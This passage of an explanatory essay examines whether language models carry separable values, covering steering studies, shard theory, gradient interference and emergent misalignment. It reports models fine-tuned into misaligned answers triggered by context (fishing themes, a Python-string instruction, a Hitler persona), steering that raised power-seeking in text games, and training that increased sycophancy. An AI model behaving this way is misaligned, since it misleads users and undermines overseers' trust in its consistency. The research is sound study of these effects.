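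If the 20 directions matched the circle perfectly, they would all lie in a single plane. Removing one would then reduce the other 19 to a single line, so the values would be hard to separate. A correlation of 0.51 is far from a perfect match, but the more a model's values resemble the human circle, the harder it is to remove one value without disturbing its neighbours and opposites.

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested methods that find a direction by training it to produce the desired answers, rather than by averaging activity. The trained directions steered about as well, but their correlations with the circle in the same model were only 0.03 to 0.12. A direction can thus change what a model writes about a value without matching how the model relates that value to others.

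The effects of further training spread in a similar way. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of one value and found that the models also expressed related values more, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on each value they tested made the models more validating and sycophantic.

Steering can also harm general ability. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), directions learned from Chinese text strengthened Chinese social values in five other languages too. But steering Qwen3-8B toward those values lowered its exam scores, most of all in the humanities, perhaps because humanities questions involve social and cultural values.

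### Moral, grammatical and economic good

The values on these lists are related by design, whereas Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, chose three kinds of "good" that should be unrelated: moral, grammatical and economic. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs. They then made one set of 68 sentences by adding increasing numbers of grammatical errors to these, and another set of 68 by adding an irrelevant object to the scene, such as a cheap or an expensive watch.

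Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated across the first set of sentences (r = 0.05), but the ratings from several open models were clearly correlated (0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B). On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water at 9.29. Moral content influenced grammar ratings in this way, but grammatical errors hardly affected moral ratings. The effect persisted when Cho and colleagues matched the sentences for how predictable they were to the model (r = 0.40), though large closed models did not show it.

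Economic ratings were even more mixed with morality, including in some small closed models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they correlated at 0.73 with moral ratings and at no more than 0.3 with the object's retail price. This result is harder to interpret because the models rated whole sentences, and a donated kidney is arguably worth a lot. It is also unclear whether people would have rated the sentences differently, because Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with retail prices, not with human ratings.

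For the intervention, they calculated a moral direction from separate sentences about good and bad actions. Removing it had no reliable effect, so they flipped it instead, changing activity x to

x − 2(x·v)v

where v has length 1. A sentence that reads 3 on the moral direction then reads −3. In Qwen2.5-7B, flipping the direction in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. The economic ratings improved, with their correlation with price rising from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and the grammar ratings improved too. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B gave similar results.

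The moral direction thus affects moral judgment differently from the other two, but flipping a direction is different from removing it. If moral information reached the price ratings only through this direction, flipping it would reverse the error without reducing it. Perhaps the information also reaches the ratings in other ways, and the flipped direction partly cancels it. That would also explain why removing the direction had so little effect.

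Flipping the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse, as expected. Flipping the economic direction had no consistent effect on economic ratings, probably because those ratings were already poor. Models without post-training showed the same overlap in their activity, so the overlap probably comes from ordinary text. Cho and colleagues note that people use the word "good" for all three.

### Value as the chance of success

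In Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, "value neurons" means something else. As in reinforcement learning, it refers to the expected reward r from a state s:

V(s) = E[r | s]

Here r is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so V is the chance that the model answers correctly. Xu and colleagues trained a small probe to predict V from a layer's activity, then discarded the inputs that the probe relied on least. The probe predicted V about as well with fewer than 1% of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, although they are entries of the residual stream and not neurons of a multilayer perceptron.

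Before the model had written anything, the value neurons predicted with modest accuracy whether it would answer a question correctly. They ranked a question it would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length alone.

The "dopamine neurons" track unexpected changes in the chance of success, called prediction errors. If the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a paragraph of reasoning, the error is about +0.5, and if a mistake lowers the chance, the error is negative. Xu and colleagues estimated these chances by having the model finish its answer many times from each point. They also used a probe on the dopamine neurons to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step. This raised accuracy on a set of maths problems to 72.3% on average in three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

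V only estimates how likely success is, while the reward determines which outcome counts as success. A chess player who wants to win and a parent who wants to lose to a child can both be 90% sure of success, in opposite positions. In the mouse, hunger makes food more rewarding, and dopamine responds to that. The neurons that Xu and colleagues found resemble the parts of this system that estimate success or respond to reward. They don't determine what is rewarding, so they are not candidates for a moral value or a motive. Neither is the direction in *The Value Axis* (2026), which represents whether a model is on the right track. Steering along it changes the model's stated confidence and how often it backtracks.

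A value fragment could contain such an estimate, as each of the grid agent's four networks did for its own need. But those networks had separate rewards, while here a single standard, correctness, defines V.

It is also unclear whether the value neurons only estimate success. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to zero, testing four layers one at a time. Average accuracy on the maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while removing random coordinates left it at 74.6%. In one layer, the ablation also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points. Losing an estimate of success shouldn't by itself reduce accuracy this much, so these coordinates probably do other work too. Xu and colleagues warn that the value neurons may overlap with the few coordinates that have unusually large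 activity, and they call the intervention results preliminary.

### Removal, ranking and choice

The three tests proposed at the start for a part that carries a value give the following results.

| Study | Selective removal | Ranks outcomes | Choice beyond questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Not tested on other values | Partly: written answers changed | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | Partly: largest drops mostly on the matching value | Partly: support for options changed | Not tested |
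| Han and colleagues | Not tested: they added or amplified, but did not remove | Partly: advice on dilemmas changed | Yes, for two values |
| Cho and colleagues | Partly: moral ratings worsened, others improved | Not tested: ratings of sentences, not preferences | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | Between reasoning and recall, not between values | Not tested | Not tested |

None of the five studies combined a full double dissociation between two values with a check on general ability. Hu and colleagues' design, with 12 values and 12 ablations, was suited to testing for a double dissociation, but they did not measure what else the models lost. Han and colleagues checked general knowledge and limited the steering strength so that exam scores fell by less than 5 points.

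The ranking test is whether preferences change while beliefs about the facts stay the same. The result for one of Han and colleagues' dilemmas comes close to meeting it. In the dilemma, a team leader must decide whether to ask a struggling employee to work overtime before a deadline. The unsteered model suggested talking to him and offering flexible hours, while the model steered toward Benevolence explicitly advised against asking him to work overtime. But the judge in these experiments decided which answer expressed the value more strongly, not which option the model preferred. Steering also changes vocabulary. Under steering toward Achievement with the prompted vector, words such as "achievement", "growth" and "goals" became frequent, so a judge could score such an answer higher even if the advice were the same. These studies also didn't test the steered models with factual questions about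 the same situations, so steering might have changed the models' beliefs about the facts. The cheese channels in the maze solver have the same ambiguity.

Only Han and colleagues went beyond questionnaires and written advice. They had Qwen2.5-7B play MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records how often a player seeks power or breaks ethical rules. Compared with the unsteered model, adding the default Power vector raised the power-seeking score by 6.6% and the violation score by 9.0%, while the prompted Power vector raised them by 11.3% and 12.3%. Both Benevolence vectors lowered the power-seeking score by about 3%. The default one lowered the violation score by 9.8% and the prompted one by 7.5%.

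These effects are modest, but the games differ greatly from the user queries that supplied the vectors, so the vectors affect more than the answers to one kind of question. Power and Benevolence may still not be separate parts, because they conflict in Schwartz's theory and a single direction running from selfish to kind could produce the same results. Telling these possibilities apart would require removing each direction in turn during play and measuring the pursuit of both values, along with values on neither side, such as Security or Stimulation.

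## Whether modules could hold separate values despite shared parameters

Nobody has yet shown that an ordinary trained network contains two values that can be removed independently. Such values might still exist, and shard theory gives a reason to expect them. The main reason for doubt is that a single loss trains every weight. We can assess how strong this argument is by working out how a training step on one task affects another task.

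### What shard theory claims

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory to explain human values, and they apply the same ideas to trained networks. In their view, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, rather than giving the learner a goal. On the podcast AXRP, Pope called reward the chisel that shapes an agent's values, as opposed to the thing the agent values.

Suppose a baby reaches out with probability p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ turns any number into a probability. Here x₁ is 1 if juice is in view and 0 if not, and x₂ does the same for a smiling adult. After the baby reaches and receives a reward r, a simple learning rule changes each weight by

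η · r · (1 − p) · xᵢ

If only juice is in view, p is 0.5, and ηr is 0.1, then w₁ grows by 0.05 and w₂ doesn't change. The baby is now more likely to reach when it sees juice, even though its decision rule includes no term for reward.

A learner rewarded in many different situations develops many influences on its choices, which Pope and Turner call shards. Each shard is most active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. Some are reflexes, while others draw on the agent's general knowledge and ability to plan. Only shards that rank outcomes would count as value fragments.

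Pope uses the theory to explain why people hide biscuits from themselves. If seeing a biscuit activates a strong desire, the influences that are active beforehand can lead a person to hide the packet. Someone who placed fixed values on biscuits and fitness could weigh the two, and would gain nothing by hiding it.

In a reply to the essay *Unpacking shard theory as hunch, question, theory, and insight*, Turner imagined a neural network agent trained on mazes whose exit is red and always lies somewhere in the right half. He expects one part of the policy to raise the scores of moves to the right and another to raise the scores of moves toward red things, rather than the agent learning a single goal of reaching the exit.

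The agent's right-going and red-seeking parts would be loosely connected subnetworks whose outputs are added together just before the network picks a move. Suppose the right-going part adds 2 to the score for "right", and the red-seeking part adds 3 to the score for "up" because something red is visible in that direction. A softmax over the two scores makes the agent go up 73% of the time. Without the red-seeking part it goes right 88% of the time, and without the right-going part it goes up 95% of the time.

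Other internal arrangements could produce the same 73%. The network might first classify its situation and then compute a single move, so that nothing competes at the output. Or its computations might be so entangled that every reward shifts all of them a little. Behaviour alone therefore cannot confirm shard theory's account of what happens inside a network.

### Objections to the theory

*Unpacking shard theory* argues that shard theory has so far been more a language for describing how values form than a set of claims that could turn out false. Turner conceded that calling it a theory may have been a mistake, and offered the maze example as an informal prediction. The cheese-seeking maze solver later matched the behavioural half of that prediction, but the network had no clearly separate parts for its two goals.

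A different objection is that varied training should eliminate such partial goals. Going right is a good stand-in for reaching the exit only while every exit is on the right. As the number of tasks grows, fewer stand-ins earn full reward on all of them, and training should increasingly favour agents that pursue reward itself or something very close to it. This objection seems right but incomplete. Training can act against a stand-in only where following it reduces reward, and several stand-ins that together cover the training situations can earn as much reward as one accurate goal.

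Separate influences might also form and then merge. Two influences that keep counteracting each other would both achieve more with a fixed rate of exchange between them, and an agent with fixed rates among all its influences has, in effect, one utility function. Pope said that he used to expect this outcome. He now thinks it would take too much computation, probably an exponentially large amount, because finding the right rates means predicting every situation the agent will meet and how active each influence will be there. Finding approximate rates that cover only common situations would take much less computation, though.

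### The argument from shared parameters

The case against separate values doesn't depend on shard theory. It runs roughly like this:

1. One loss determines the update to every weight, so training adjusts all parts of the network toward the same end.
2. Every part of a transformer reads from and adds to one residual stream, so later parts can correct or outweigh what earlier parts contribute.
3. Parts that pull in inconsistent directions cost the agent reward, and training changes them until they stop.

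On this view, a network may have parts, but they end up serving one set of priorities.

Every update comes from the same loss, but the size of each weight's update depends on how that weight affected the current example, which is why the baby's w₂ didn't move. The residual stream doesn't force signals to mix either, because it can carry several along perpendicular directions, and a later layer can read one without the others. Something still has to combine the signals before the agent acts, as with hunger and thirst.

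Whether training corrects inconsistent values depends on whether the inconsistency affects the loss. Suppose an agent pays a coin to swap tea for coffee in one room and another coin to swap coffee for tea in the next. If it keeps walking between the rooms, it will lose all its coins. Training that includes such walks, and bases reward partly on the coins the agent has left, will correct this. But if every training episode takes place in a single room, and each swap earns reward in its own room, the contradiction never affects the loss.

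### What a step on one task does to another

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. A training step on A changes the parameters by −η g_A. For a small step, the loss on B changes by g_B times the change in the parameters, as *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives:

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

Suppose a network has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1, and gradients g_A = (1, 0.2) and g_B = (0.1, 1) for the losses on A and B. The dot product of the gradients is 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, so a training step on A changes the loss on B by about −0.03 and the loss on A by about −0.104. B improves a little without any training of its own, which Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call transfer in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. They call the effect interference when the dot product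 is negative. If g_B were (−0.5, 1), the dot product would be −0.3, and the same step would raise the loss on B by about 0.03.

If a gate lets only the first weight act during task A and only the second during task B, the gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, so training on A leaves B unchanged to first order. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) extends this to whole networks by dividing the parameters into blocks. The dot product is then a sum with one term per block, and every term is zero if the tasks share no blocks.

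Gradients can also be perpendicular when both tasks use both weights, as with (1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1). This protects B less well because the gradients turn as the weights change, so the next step may harm B. Large steps also have effects that the formula doesn't capture.

Adding up block by block also shows why transfer between two tasks is weak evidence that they share a goal. Suppose A is finding food and B is finding water. Two weights serve perception, a third sets how much food counts, and a fourth sets how much water counts. The gradients might be

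g_A = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)

g_B = (0.4, 0.2, 0, 1)

The dot product is again 0.3, but all of it comes from perception. Training on food makes the agent better at finding water without changing how much it values water. The agent's priorities would therefore stay separate even though its skills share parameters.

Riemer and colleagues point out that sharing weights creates room for both transfer and interference. They proposed training on a pair of examples with the loss

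L₁ + L₂ − α (g₁ · g₂)

The last term rewards gradients that point the same way. It would encourage a network to share parameters where two examples agree and to use different ones where they conflict. Standard training has no such explicit term, so conflict between two goals does not by itself guarantee that the network will use different parameters for them.

How much tasks interfere in practice depends on the network. *MorphAct* (2026) measured interference in a robot policy that handled several tasks, by taking single training steps on one task and checking the loss on others. All 260 steps reduced the loss on the batch they used, by 2.38% on average, and the largest increase on any other task was 0.80%. Interference was small even though the tasks shared a policy, but these were single steps from one checkpoint, and small effects in a consistent direction could add up over thousands of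 steps.

### Training that spreads and training that stays put

Researchers can test something closer to values in language models. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without being asked to, may also start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment looks like a case where shared parameters keep a model's values from staying separate. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a model can learn only the narrow behaviour, but general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the same work, explains that the general solution reaches a lower loss on the training data for a weight change of the same size. The researchers had to add a penalty during training to keep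 the behaviour narrow. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model reverted to general misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a way to limit the spread of misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but it gave some when the same questions had a maritime theme. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Training on the harmless recipes had penalised bad behaviour except in contexts related to fish.

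The gap was wider with code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25.0% with an instruction to format each answer as a Python string.

Another of their experiments is evidence against separate values. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The conversations reduced misalignment both with and without the coding instruction, although none of them contained it. The rate with the instruction fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it. Training in one context therefore corrected most of the misalignment in the other, as we would expect if the two contexts use some of the same parameters.

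A model can behave as if two contexts were the same even when their instructions have opposite meanings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when instructed to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. Some of the resulting models also identified as Hitler under a similarly worded instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, compared the subspaces that a model's activations occupied on training prompts and on test prompts, measured at the last token of each prompt. The more these subspaces overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to shift the activations on the two sets of prompts. This is only a correlation, but the gradient argument predicts it.

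Emergent misalignment is itself an unreliable basis for conclusions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. When answer lengths were matched, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The study also found little evidence of a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but reports that its measured strength depends heavily on the judge and the threshold. It also reports that no one has established why narrow training has such broad effects.

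The safer conclusion from this evidence is that shared parameters unify goals where contexts overlap and where training penalises inconsistency, but leave room for different goals elsewhere. Treating every difference between contexts as a separate value would overstate the evidence.

### Conflict without separate parts

A model that behaves well in conversation and badly in code need not contain a good part and a bad part. Suppose it scores each outcome o in context c as

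score = s(c) · v(o)

where v(o) measures how much the outcome helps people. If s is +1 in conversation and −1 in code, the model's preferences in the two contexts are exact opposites. Yet there is only one evaluating part, and removing v abolishes both preferences together. A second model could have two evaluators, one for each context, and behave identically. Only in the second could an ablation remove the bad preference and spare the good one. Dubiński and colleagues write of conditional personas, and their results fit either design.

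A network could hold several values even if a single function describes everything it does. Pope notes that researchers can rewrite some networks as procedures that minimise a single "energy function" and get exactly the same outputs. But that function is no easier to interpret than the weights, and researchers can't read from it what the network prefers in the world.

### Which part could carry a value

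To carry a value, a module must survive further training and keep influencing a decision for as long as the decision takes. It must also be able to change the choice when other concerns favor a different option.

Separation helps a part of the network survive training on other things, but it can also leave that part with too few gradient updates to offset weight decay, which shrinks weights whether or not they receive a gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, an unused weight loses about 45% of its size over 20,000 steps. A value that matters only in rare situations would fade unless training kept returning to those situations or the part holding it was also useful for something else.

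**Weight clusters.** A cluster's connections stay in place from one token to the next, so it could last long enough to hold a value. It is harder to find a cluster with a distinct function. In image networks, silencing a cluster harmed performance more evenly across classes than silencing random neurons did, and forcing the clusters apart did not make them specialise. A cluster could also compete only through what its mixed set of neurons adds to the output.

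**Subspaces.** Once a layer writes along a direction in the residual stream, every later layer can read it, and the same neurons can carry two perpendicular directions. The model has to produce the activity along them anew at each token, but attention can bring it forward from earlier positions. The two directions compete where later components read both and turn them into scores for the next token.

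*Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues that nothing about gradient descent should concentrate the imprint of "shards", its term for pieces of the outside world that shape the training data, in any one place in the weights or activations. One reader replied that the imprint could still be separable in another description of the weights, one that ignores neurons and layers. Another argued that a model needs to detect when a given pressure applies, and that later computations work better by reading one shared signal than by maintaining many incomplete copies. That is a good reason to expect a direction for "someone could get hurt here", but a weaker reason to expect one for caring about it, because several opposed concerns could use the same factual signal.

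A circuit can include everything needed to act on a value, from recognising the situation to favouring an option. It can also suppress alternatives. When GPT-2 completes a sentence that names two people, for example, some attention heads suppress the repeated name so that others can copy the remaining one. But a circuit is defined by a particular behaviour, so a value would be carried by the part that recurs in the circuits for many choices. That part might be a few components that write along one direction, in which case the circuit and the subspace would be two descriptions of the same thing.

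Experts have the best protection during training, because an expert's own weights receive no gradient from a token when the router leaves that expert out, as in the gated example. But the router selects experts again for every token in every layer, so an expert that favours honesty could be active for one word of an answer and absent for the next.

An expert that holds a value such as honesty could affect a whole response in several ways, even if it is active for only some tokens. The router could select it whenever honesty is at stake, but then much of the value would lie in the router, which determines when honesty is relevant. The expert could write a signal into the residual stream that attention carries to later tokens, but the value would then persist as a direction rather than in the expert. Training could also restrict each document to one pool of experts, as EMO does, although EMO's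 pools are organized by subject rather than by aim. Finally, an expert could run on every token, but load balancing works against this, and a permanently shared expert would serve every purpose rather than one value.

The most plausible arrangement is therefore a mixture in which weights in several places detect a concern, a direction in the model's activations represents it, and shared later layers weigh it against other concerns. The model's own text could help it stick to a choice, because once it has written that it will decline a request, that sentence can influence every later token. This could produce something like the mouse's long runs of eating or drinking, without any one component staying active throughout.

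### Why brains have an easier time

Brains also combine their drives before acting, so shared machinery doesn't rule out separate values. But brains, unlike trained neural networks, have a separate source for each drive. For example, the signal that an animal needs salt doesn't have to come from the same learning process by which the animal finds out where salt is.

Pope described an experiment that shows the difference this makes. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a substance that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although their experience of it had been entirely unpleasant. Pope's explanation is that the genome supplies a detector for salt in the mouth, and the brain learns which things predict the detector's activity. When the body lacks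 salt, an innate signal can make those things attractive without any new reward.

Twin studies find that many human traits, including some attitudes, are partly heritable, which seems to fit poorly with the idea that values are learned from simple rewards. Pope expects genes to account for roughly half the variation in most traits, but mainly by adjusting the reward signals and how learned knowledge connects to them. If so, a small innate component could be enough to keep one drive distinct from the others.

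An ordinary language model has one loss during training and no sensors for different needs when it runs. Its nearest equivalent may be a method Pope discussed, in which developers label each piece of training text as good or bad behaviour and later supply the "good" label to get good behaviour. He suggested using separate labels for politeness, factual accuracy and other qualities. Each label would then work a little like the salt signal, raising one tendency on demand, though the same weights could still produce all these tendencies.
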